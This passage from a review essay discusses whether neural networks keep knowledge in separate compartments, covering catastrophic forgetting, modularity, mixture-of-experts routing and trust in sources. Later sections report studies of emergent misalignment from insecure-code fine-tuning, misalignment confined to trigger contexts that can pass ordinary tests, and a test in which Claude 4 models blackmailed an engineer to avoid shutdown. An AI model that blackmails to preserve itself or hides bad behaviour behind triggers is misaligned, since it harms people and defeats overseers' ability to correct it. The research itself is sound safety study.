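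Besides dividing the knowledge base, Cyc's engineers named the microtheories, recorded which ones inherit from which, and designed rules for rewriting statements that move between them. Egan's argument explains why an agent might want to keep its beliefs in separate parts, but not how to keep track of the parts or move statements between them safely. Much of the trouble with Cyc came from trying to do these two things. Suppose P is true in one context and "If P, then Q" is true in another. Lenat and Marcus still describe where Q should hold as one of the most important questions about contexts.

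People seem to have far fewer labels and rules of this kind. The friend on the stairs had no label showing which map was in use and no rule for using information from the other one. Cyc's engineers could at least trace a wrong answer to a misplaced statement and move that statement.

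## Small networks with several tasks: when training produces separate parts

Engineers divided Cyc's knowledge by hand. Nobody does this for an ordinary neural network, so any divisions in its knowledge must come from training. Egan explains how division can benefit an agent, but training favours only what improves the training score.

### What training penalises

Egan's driver saves effort by leaving most beliefs alone, but dividing a network into compartments saves no such effort in ordinary training. At each step, the training program calculates a change for every weight, which takes about as long whether the new text bears on one topic or on all of them. Every weight also takes part in processing every input. A network with a compartment for Baltimore would therefore take no less computation to update or run than one without.

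The pretraining score doesn't measure how many connections the network has or how much of its storage a fact takes up. Storage affects the score indirectly, because the number of weights is fixed and a crowded network predicts worse. Many developers also add a small penalty for large weights.

We should therefore expect separate parts when separation improves predictions or when something other than prediction penalizes connections. We have no reason to expect separation that would only help the network later, for instance by making it easier to correct, unless training also rewards that benefit.

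A toy example shows the difference. A network performs two tasks, each of which depends on one weight. The error on each task is the squared distance between the weight and the best value for that task. The table gives the total error on both tasks after training.

| How the network uses its weights | The tasks need different values (1 and −1) | The tasks need the same value (1) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared weight, tasks mixed together in training | 2 | 0 |
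| One shared weight, first task and then second | 4 | 0 |
| A separate weight for each task | 0 | 0 |

When the tasks need different values, a shared weight trained on both settles at 0, with an error of 1 on each task. Separate weights remove this error, so mixed training should tend to separate the tasks. When the tasks need the same value, shared and separate weights score equally well. A penalty of 0.1 for each weight would then favour sharing, but separate weights would still score better for tasks that need different values.

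A network can have separate parts without having fragmented beliefs, because fragmentation concerns the content of the beliefs rather than the wiring. A network is modular if it divides into parts with many connections inside each part and few between them. A calculator could have one circuit for adding and another for square roots and never give contradictory answers. A network with no visible parts could still output "the bridge is open" in one context and "the bridge is closed" in another. Modular wiring may make such contradictions more likely, because a change in one part may not reach another.

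### Learning one thing after another

Interference, the damage that new learning does to old, is the most obvious reason for a network to keep its tasks apart. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989). They trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After another five rounds it was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list much more gradually.

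Separate storage would have preserved the old sums, but nothing in training favored it. While the network was learning to add two, its score didn't depend on adding one, so losing the old sums didn't hurt that score. In the toy example, a shared weight trained on the second task alone reaches an error of 0 on that task, as a separate weight would. The extra error appears only when the shared weight is tested on the first task again.

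In this kind of forgetting, new knowledge replaces the old instead of sitting beside it, so it isn't fragmentation. But some of the old knowledge may survive even when the network can't use it. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten everything and found that they often relearned the material very quickly. These networks resemble the woman who can't recall Gretl's name but recognises it at once, although they need further training and she needs only a question. Later researchers found that networks sometimes lose more of the old knowledge than this.

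French's own remedy was to reduce the overlap between the patterns of activity that a network uses for different items. He added a training step that strengthened the most active units and weakened the others, so that each item relied on only a few. The networks then forgot much less, as long as they did not have too many items to learn. But networks with such sparse patterns are worse at handling new examples, because learning one item helps them less with others.

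Mixing the tasks is another remedy, and a similar effect appears in rats. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. Relearning the 40-second delay took them as long as if they had never known it. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. French infers that learning the delays together gave the rats a different internal representation of them, much as it would in a simple network.

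Pretraining a language model is more like the second case, because the developers mix texts on many subjects. A model that forgot chemistry while training on legal texts would soon score worse. Mixed training therefore favors keeping conflicting tasks apart, while training on one subject at a time mostly allows forgetting. Forgetting is still a problem for networks that learn in sequence. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that deep networks "almost completely lack this ability to learn continually", although they rival people in other respects.

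### Charging for connections

Biologists have long wondered why animal brains and other living networks are modular. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules arise when an organism's goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. A network with a part for each subproblem can meet a new goal by rewiring a few connections between the parts. Simulations supported this, but the effect depends on how often the goals change, and some kinds of network don't show it.

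Modules may not require changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that they can arise when a single organism has to produce new patterns of gene activity under some conditions while preserving old patterns under others. This is closer to a language model's situation, since the model has to continue both legal contracts and nursery rhymes with the same weights.

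Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler explanation, that pressure to keep connections few and short makes networks modular. They used networks with eight inputs, which represented the pixels of a small artificial eye. A network had to detect whether both the left and right halves contained a certain kind of pattern. Over 25,000 generations, a program copied the better networks with small random changes. In one version, a network's success depended only on its answers. In the other, it also depended, less strongly, on having few, short connections.

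Q, the score used to measure modularity, is the share of connections that stay within modules minus the share expected by chance. In a network split into two equal modules, half of the connections would fall within modules by chance, so Q can't exceed 0.5. The typical score was 0.42 with the penalty for connections and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs were in different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none without it.

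The modular networks were also better at the task and adapted much faster. When the experimenters changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with the penalty on connections typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. Yet this advantage had not made the other networks modular, as we would expect if a benefit matters only when training rewards it. Clune and colleagues found perfect solutions at every level of modularity, so selecting only for correct answers did not favour the modular ones.

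To separate the effect of penalizing connections from the benefit of modularity, the researchers gave some networks a problem with no natural parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The penalty still made the networks more modular, though less so than on the divided problem. They say modularity arises as a by-product of limiting connections and then turns out to be useful. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found the same for hierarchy, meaning modules made of smaller modules. Without a penalty on connections, networks did not evolve hierarchy even when the task was hierarchical.

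Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, then asked whether such networks also forget less. Their simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. Summer and winter each had four foods, and the seasons alternated for three years. An animal that remembered which foods were safe last summer could eat well as soon as summer returned. An animal scored 1 if it ate all the good food and none of the poison, and 0.5 if it ate everything or nothing.

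| Treatment | Normal memory | Memory wiped at the end of each season |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for connections | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Charge for connections | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The networks without the charge did much better when the experimenters erased what they had learned, so their memories of the previous season were evidently interfering with new learning. The networks with the charge did slightly worse without their memories, so those memories had been helping them.

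It is less clear that modules were the reason. The penalty on connections cut their typical number from 82 to 35.5 but raised the modularity score Q only from 0.20 to 0.25, and performance tracked the number of connections more closely than it tracked modularity. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that fewer connections might reduce forgetting by themselves. The penalty also made little difference (0.72 against 0.70) when the networks could not switch learning on and off in particular connections. Standard training has no direct counterpart to this switching.

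The networks held no conflicting information in either experiment. Summer and winter foods had separate inputs, so what an animal learned about one season couldn't contradict what it learned about the other. Even if a berry had been safe in summer and poisonous in winter, a module for each season could have stored two truths, like Cyc's separate microtheories for Timmy in the well and Timmy at home.

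### Learning to add twice

Evolution that penalizes connections differs greatly from how developers train networks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separate parts in networks trained in the usual way. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and searched for a small subset of weights that could perform one part of the task with the rest switched off. They also switched off only that subset to see what else depended on it.

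In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. It used partly different weights for the two operations, especially in its middle layers. This fits the first column of the toy table, because adding and multiplying require different calculations.

Another experiment resembles the case in the second column. Networks received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. One adding circuit would be enough for both tasks, but each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs, and the networks learned addition separately for each pair. When the researchers removed the weights that a simple network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on the second sum fell only to 94%. In a network with a form of memory, which could have done the sums one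 after the other, accuracy after the removal was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

These copies use more weights than a single circuit would, and each has to learn addition from scratch, so they don't save effort. They don't keep errors from spreading either. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has no easy way to send numbers from different places to the same circuit and return the results. If they are right, the duplication is a by-product of how the network gets its information, much like beliefs that stay separate because nobody has connected them.

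They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. The network could have learned to undo each shuffle in its first layer and reused the later layers for every task. Instead, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. We would expect this if training did nothing to discourage the use of new weights while some were still free. When the researchers deliberately favoured weights already in use, the network shared many of them in its later layers, so sharing was possible.

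The double-addition network is a clear case of separate wiring with consistent content, since both of its circuits add correctly. But the circuits agree only because both were trained. If someone retrained the first to follow a different addition rule, the second would presumably stay the same, because it uses different weights. The network would then have two conflicting rules for the same operation, each tied to certain inputs, and its knowledge would be fragmented in the sense that matters to Egan.

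Duplication can also leave gaps in a network's abilities. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. They then kept only the weights needed for a set of commands in which "jump" always appeared alone, though other verbs appeared in combinations. The reduced network was much worse at combining "jump" with other words, even though the rules were the same for every verb. The full network evidently used extra weights for particular combinations rather than one rule for all of them.

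### One picture from two networks

More recent work examines whether something similar happens in large models. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance can hide a badly organised network. Their main example is a network that draws a single picture of a skull. It receives the position of a point and gives the colour there, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do.

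The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, with no final target. Kumar and colleagues then gave a network with the same layout random weights and trained it in the standard way to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The bred network represents the skull's symmetry early on and uses the same information for both sides. The trained network builds each side separately and becomes symmetrical only in its final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

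They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect each other. In a modular network, by contrast, one part would hold everything about the mouth, and changing it would not affect the eyes. If an agent's beliefs were fractured and entangled, corrections would not reach every belief they should, and errors would also spread to unrelated beliefs.

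Kumar and colleagues partly attribute this to the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later features could build on it. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus problems before its general arithmetic is good. Improvements in one would then not carry over to the other.

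The skull example shows that this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Learning symmetry does little to help a network draw one picture, but it might help a network that had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

Their evidence from language models is harder to interpret. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers on all three attempts, but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten on all three. They conclude that it used different procedures for different objects. It might instead have had one procedure for adding and sometimes fed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 got both sums right, but that doesn't prove it had a single procedure, since the trained skull network also gave perfect answers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally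 that the flaws of such networks are largely invisible if one checks only how they perform on ordinary inputs.

A model can also use several partial methods without being fragmented. Kumar and colleagues cite research on Anthropic's Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that a number around 40 plus one around 50 is around 92. If a model combines this rule with other calculations on the same sum, the parts work together. The model would be more like Egan's cases if it used one method for sums about money and another for sums about geese, and the two gave conflicting answers.

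### Models with built-in experts

Many large language models now have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers replace certain layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router. For each token (a word or part of one), the router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6%.

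A mixture-of-experts design introduces one of Egan's conditions that ordinary training lacks, because leaving most of the network idle saves computation on every token. But developers choose to divide the network into experts, and training determines only what each expert does.

Researchers have mostly not found that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize in subjects such as medicine or law, as the name suggests. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experts tend to divide by topic if the router makes one choice for a whole passage. If it chooses separately for each token, they more often divide by grammatical category, such as nouns and verbs.

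Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think that both descriptions are too simple. They had a language model label hundreds of experts from the text on which each was most active, and found that experts typically perform narrow tasks. One expert might close brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, rather than deal with mathematics in general.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found experts less tidily divided by subject. The paper broke the models' internal activity into thousands of recognisable features and, for each expert, picked the 20 that best predicted when the router would choose it. It then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. The average was 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and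 10.8 in OLMoE. A typical expert therefore handles many unrelated subjects, though not an entirely random selection.

These findings may be compatible, because Herbst and colleagues looked at when an expert has a large effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at when the router selects it. The router might select an expert for many subjects even if the expert has a large effect on only a few.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixture, one of which is interference. Two subjects that rarely come up together can share an expert without interfering with each other, while closely related subjects are more likely to interfere. The driver keeps Baltimore and New Brunswick in separate compartments because they are seldom needed together, whereas a router might put them in the same expert for that reason.

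The other explanation is that developers penalise the router for overusing some experts, since otherwise it would send all the text to a few of them. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts. This seems less convincing for OLMoE, because its batches of four million tokens hold a thousand passages of 4,000 tokens each, presumably enough for a good range of subjects.

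Specialisation by subject does appear at a finer level, among the individual neurons inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models and picked out the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most when the model processed a given kind of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Chance alone would give about 6%. The neurons for a subject were spread unevenly over many experts, and the router tended to select the experts that had more than their share.

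The format of a task mattered too. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same kind of material shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A model would need some different neurons to choose a letter than to compose a paragraph even if it drew on exactly the same facts, so the lower overlap doesn't by itself show that the model knows some things when choosing an answer but not when writing one.

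The same caution applies to experts generally. They mainly divide computation. Each expert adds its output to a running state that all later layers can use, and a token passes through different experts in successive layers. Later experts can therefore use a fact supplied by an earlier one, which makes the arrangement closer to a single shared representation than to several separate ones.

Knowledge could still become partitioned if the router failed to select the right expert. For example, a single power supply serves the stations in both of the driver's cities. If this fact were stored in an expert that the router selects for text about electricity but not for text about timetables, the model could state it in one conversation and fail to use it in another where it mattered, like the friend in the power cut. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to different kinds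 of text, and Lasy and colleagues measured what predicts the router's choices. But to find out whether a model makes the friend's mistake, researchers would have to test a particular fact in different contexts and see where the model fails to use it.

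## Bad training data: whether its effects spread or stay contained

A language model learns from encyclopedias and from forums full of rumour, and it doesn't choose its training texts. In this it resembles Egan's agent, who is stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs. A model that was good at containing errors would rely less on what it had learned from bad sources, or at least keep that material from affecting everything else it does. Ordinary training doesn't reward this for its own sake, so we can't assume that models do it.

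### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on text from one reliable source and one unreliable one. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training texts were questions and answers, such as one saying that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions stating whom a string stood for, and each began with one of two random strings that served as a tag for its source. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, the model might read that abc was Socrates, although the answers about abc were all false of Socrates.

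The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions and answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition could be trusted. In tests, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked for the name of the person a string stood for.

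The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but it relied less on those with the unreliable tag when answering questions. Nothing in the second stage of training rewarded this mild form of quarantine, since there were no answers to get right.

The model probably wasn't checking a stored record of each definition's tag before answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions. In the standard set-up, the classifier couldn't tell which tag had introduced a string, or even whether the model had seen a definition of it.

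The difference may instead arise during learning. Each training text pushes the model's weights in some direction. The researchers found that a definition and the answers about the same person pushed the weights in more similar ways when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition therefore also moves the model towards the matching answers, even if the model doesn't store where the definition came from.

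Two results don't look much like good judgement about sources. On the direct question about names, the model did better with definitions that had a third tag, which it had never seen before, than with those that had the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, and the result reversed when they trained the model on everything at once. In another version, the tags were right for 95% of people instead of all of them. The model then relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, although it had also seen answers that showed which definitions were true.

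Labels can also affect how much a model retains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, with details such as birthdays, universities and employers, and estimated how many bits of this information the models stored. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight, so one with 100 million weights would hold 100 million bits. Mixing seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20, to 5 million bits in this example. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss to a factor of two, which would leave 50 million bits, even though the model was never told what the marker meant.

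"Useful" facts here were ones repeated often in training, whether or not they were true. The experiment is therefore better evidence about saving resources than about containing errors. Storage was scarce, and the marker helped the model use it for facts that would recur. Repetition also helped. A model trained on each useful fact 1,000 times amid the junk stored only 1.3 times less than one trained on each fact 100 times without junk.

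The format of a text may act as a label of this kind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught models the contents of the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which describes how Claude should act and why. Some models learned it from documents like those used in pretraining, and others from chats in which an assistant answered questions about its values. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and made up less. The researchers suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning information from documents, whereas the chats might partly teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. They didn't test this explanation separately.

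### From insecure code to robbing a bank

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about factual questions and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did none of this. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want.

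Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when a grading program rewarded a model for its own wrong answers, without showing it any examples.

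Errors spread differently in Egan's argument, where an agent infers other false beliefs from a false one. Nothing about robbing banks follows from a mistake about brake fluid. Wang and colleagues think the spread goes through personas that the model learned in pretraining. They broke the model's internal activity into millions of features. One feature, most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better.

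A persona could spread the effects of bad training data from one subject to others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model behaves like a mixture of two characters, a careful assistant with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with a weight of 1%. Without being asked, the careful one writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, one piece of insecure code raises the malicious character's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. The model will now give malicious answers about money and medicine too. Training rewards a shift in the same direction, because insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character, though it doesn't apply Bayes' rule and moves much more slowly.

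On this view, it is fairly reasonable for the effects of bad training data to spread in a system that learned to predict human writing. Someone who finds two deliberate security holes in a contractor's code has good reason to check for dishonesty elsewhere, such as in the contractor's invoices.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea by finding a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that carried the bad persona and removing them throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell to 0%, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had no bad training made it misaligned.

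The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in fine-tuning, when a model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping early often prevented it. This fits poorly with the two-character example, in which the model learns to write insecure code by becoming more malicious. The model may instead learn a narrow habit first, and its persona may shift only if training continues.

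*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of bad training examples spread broadly but unevenly. A model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The effects therefore seem to follow structure that already exists in the model.

Corrections can spread widely too. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although it had nothing to do with code. But the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so the health advice seems to have reduced the broad misalignment more effectively than the tendency to write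 insecure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about quick fixes for misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the experimenters matched the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

### Giving the bad examples an excuse

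Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but with requests that explained it, such as a teacher needing flawed examples for a security class. These models seemed to stay well behaved on unrelated questions, so the explanation made the difference.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method. During training, they added a short instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then left it out at test time. In a simple demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to write in capitals but still answered in English at test time. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code.

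Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In the two-character example, the model gives unrequested insecure code a probability of about 1.5%, which is a surprisal of 6.1 bits. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters supply it 90% of the time, the surprisal falls to 0.15 bits. The code is also no longer evidence of which character is writing, so the malicious character's weight stays at 1%.

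A second paper on the method, Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a simple mathematical model of the benefit and its price. Suppose training would raise a bad habit from 5% to 95%. If an instruction already brings the habit out 85% of the time, training with that instruction adds only 10 points. Let *k* be the share of any change that carries over to conversations without the instruction:

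| | Change with the instruction | Carried over if *k* = 0.8 | Carried over if *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad habit | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Useful skill | 50 points | 40 points | 10 points |

A low *k* contains the bad habit better but also confines the useful skill. Any boundary that affects truth and error alike has this drawback, and the paper recommends simple instructions to keep *k* high. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a method that uses a temporary set of extra weights instead of an instruction. The basic version suppressed the bad trait strongly but kept less of the good one than instructions did. *Inoculation Adapters* also cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment when developers used such instructions in production training that had taught a model to cheat on its tasks.

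Like the source marks that could help the walker at the cricket ground, these instructions give the learner a reason not to draw wider conclusions from a doubtful item. But the person writing the instructions has to know what is wrong with the examples, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags only identified a source, and the model learned on its own which source was better. The instructions also have to keep working in conversations that never mention them, where the results are less encouraging.

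### Where the bad behaviour goes

Dubiński and colleagues tested models that seemed to have escaped emergent misalignment by asking them questions that shared some feature with the bad training examples. For instance, they might ask a model trained on code to answer in a code template. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes, all containing something poisonous, and the rest was harmless recipes for other food. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

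| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions that resemble the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% |
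| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies Betley's original finding, because the explanation confined the misalignment but did not remove it. With the same data, GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%). The third row is the most reassuring, because further training on good chats removed nearly all the bad behaviour, even on questions that resembled the insecure code.

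The second row seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' work on mixed data, in which a model trained on health advice that was 25% bad became misaligned on ordinary questions. Wang's team needed 75% with code, but Dubiński's team saw almost no effect on ordinary questions even at 90% insecure code. A likely reason is that Wang's team mixed bad answers with good answers of the same kind, while Dubiński's team mixed code with chat. A model can easily learn to behave badly in code and well in chat, but it has more trouble learning to separate good health advice from subtly bad advice when the questions look alike. Wang's team also graded answers differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

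Adding clean data can also worsen the effects of bad data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that bad examples with little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour on certain inputs once contrasting clean data is added.

The instructions used for inoculation can bring back the behaviour they were meant to contain. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal matters, with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of the 90 questions, it said Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when the test left the instruction out, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included it.

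The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. If the model had treated the original instruction as an explanation, its opposite should have made the persona less likely. The instruction seems instead to have worked as a cue, much as Norby thinks human memories depend on cues and not on compartments. But the results varied a good deal between training runs, and a differently worded instruction confined the persona much more tightly.

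Two changes to the training reduced the problems with this boundary in some cases. The first was training a model on its own answers. In a separate experiment with deliberate lies about trivia, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's lies, and 11.6% after training on its own. After it trained on its own lies, harmless or opposite instructions no longer triggered the behaviour. The second change was training on written reasoning as well as answers. Neither change removed the problem completely, and training on a model's own answers didn't reliably help other models.

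### Good behaviour that stays in the classroom

The effects of good training can also fail to spread. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude manages a company's email in a fictional story, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Models from the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test required the model to act on its own with software tools.

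The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misconduct on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on imitations of the test did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

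Another set of examples reached the same 1% with one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on the audits. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice in line with the constitution. The assistant had no tools and was never tempted itself. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

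The two-character example suggests why the effects of training on insecure code spread so widely, while those of training on thousands of examples of good conduct hardly spread at all. Almost any character might ignore a chance to cheat and get on with its work, so an example of this is weak evidence about which character is acting. A thoughtful explanation of why cheating would be wrong is much more likely to come from a conscientious character, so it should shift the model more. Kutasov and colleagues observe that in the less effective examples, the model often just ignored the temptation. They also found that the reasons in the examples mattered more than the actions, though they don't claim to know exactly why.

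In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of this material was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers.

Even so, some of the effects of training depended on the name Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was called something else. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. This looks a lot like partitioned knowledge, although a model that treats Claude as one character among many could give both answers without contradicting itself.

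Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, is more pessimistic about such training in general. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Boundaries around contexts

Most of the boundaries in these experiments match the context in which the bad examples appeared. Training treated the poisonous fish recipes as correct answers, and nothing in the data marked them as unreliable. A mention of fish predicted a poisonous recipe, so the model learned to behave differently when fish came up. Within that context, the behaviour still spread from recipes to advice for bored fishermen.

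Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a network can divide information by reliability. Their tags were also part of the context, but the model applied what it had learned about them to new statements before any answer had shown whether those statements were true, as a useful quarantine must. The effect was small, and it depended on a label that had previously been an almost perfect guide. Without such a label, a model would have to detect that a statement conflicts with what it has already learned, as Richter's readers did with the claim that soft soap is edible. In the first stage of the experiment, the model could have done something like this by comparing the bad definitions with the answers, but it still absorbed them to some extent and answered slightly worse as a result.

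These boundaries also seem to form because they fit the data. In the toy network with two tasks, separate weights improved the score only when the tasks needed different values. Similarly, when a model is trained on insecure code alone, nothing in the data favours good behaviour in chat, and the bad behaviour spreads there. If the data include helpful chats, the model has to behave well in chat to predict them, and the misalignment is confined to code. This process does not depend on how much harm the behaviour would do on either side of the boundary. The walker's quarantine helped because it limited a doubtful belief to the one use where a mistake would do little harm, but a boundary around code leaves the bad behaviour in work where people rely heavily on these models.

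The boundary protects people who only chat with the model, and Dubiński and colleagues think the methods that produce it may still be worth using. But it also makes the remaining problem harder to find. Developers will catch a model that behaves badly everywhere in their first test and can retrain it, but if it behaves badly only when a question looks like code, it can pass the usual tests and they may see no reason to correct it.

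## Teaching a language model a new fact: how far the update travels

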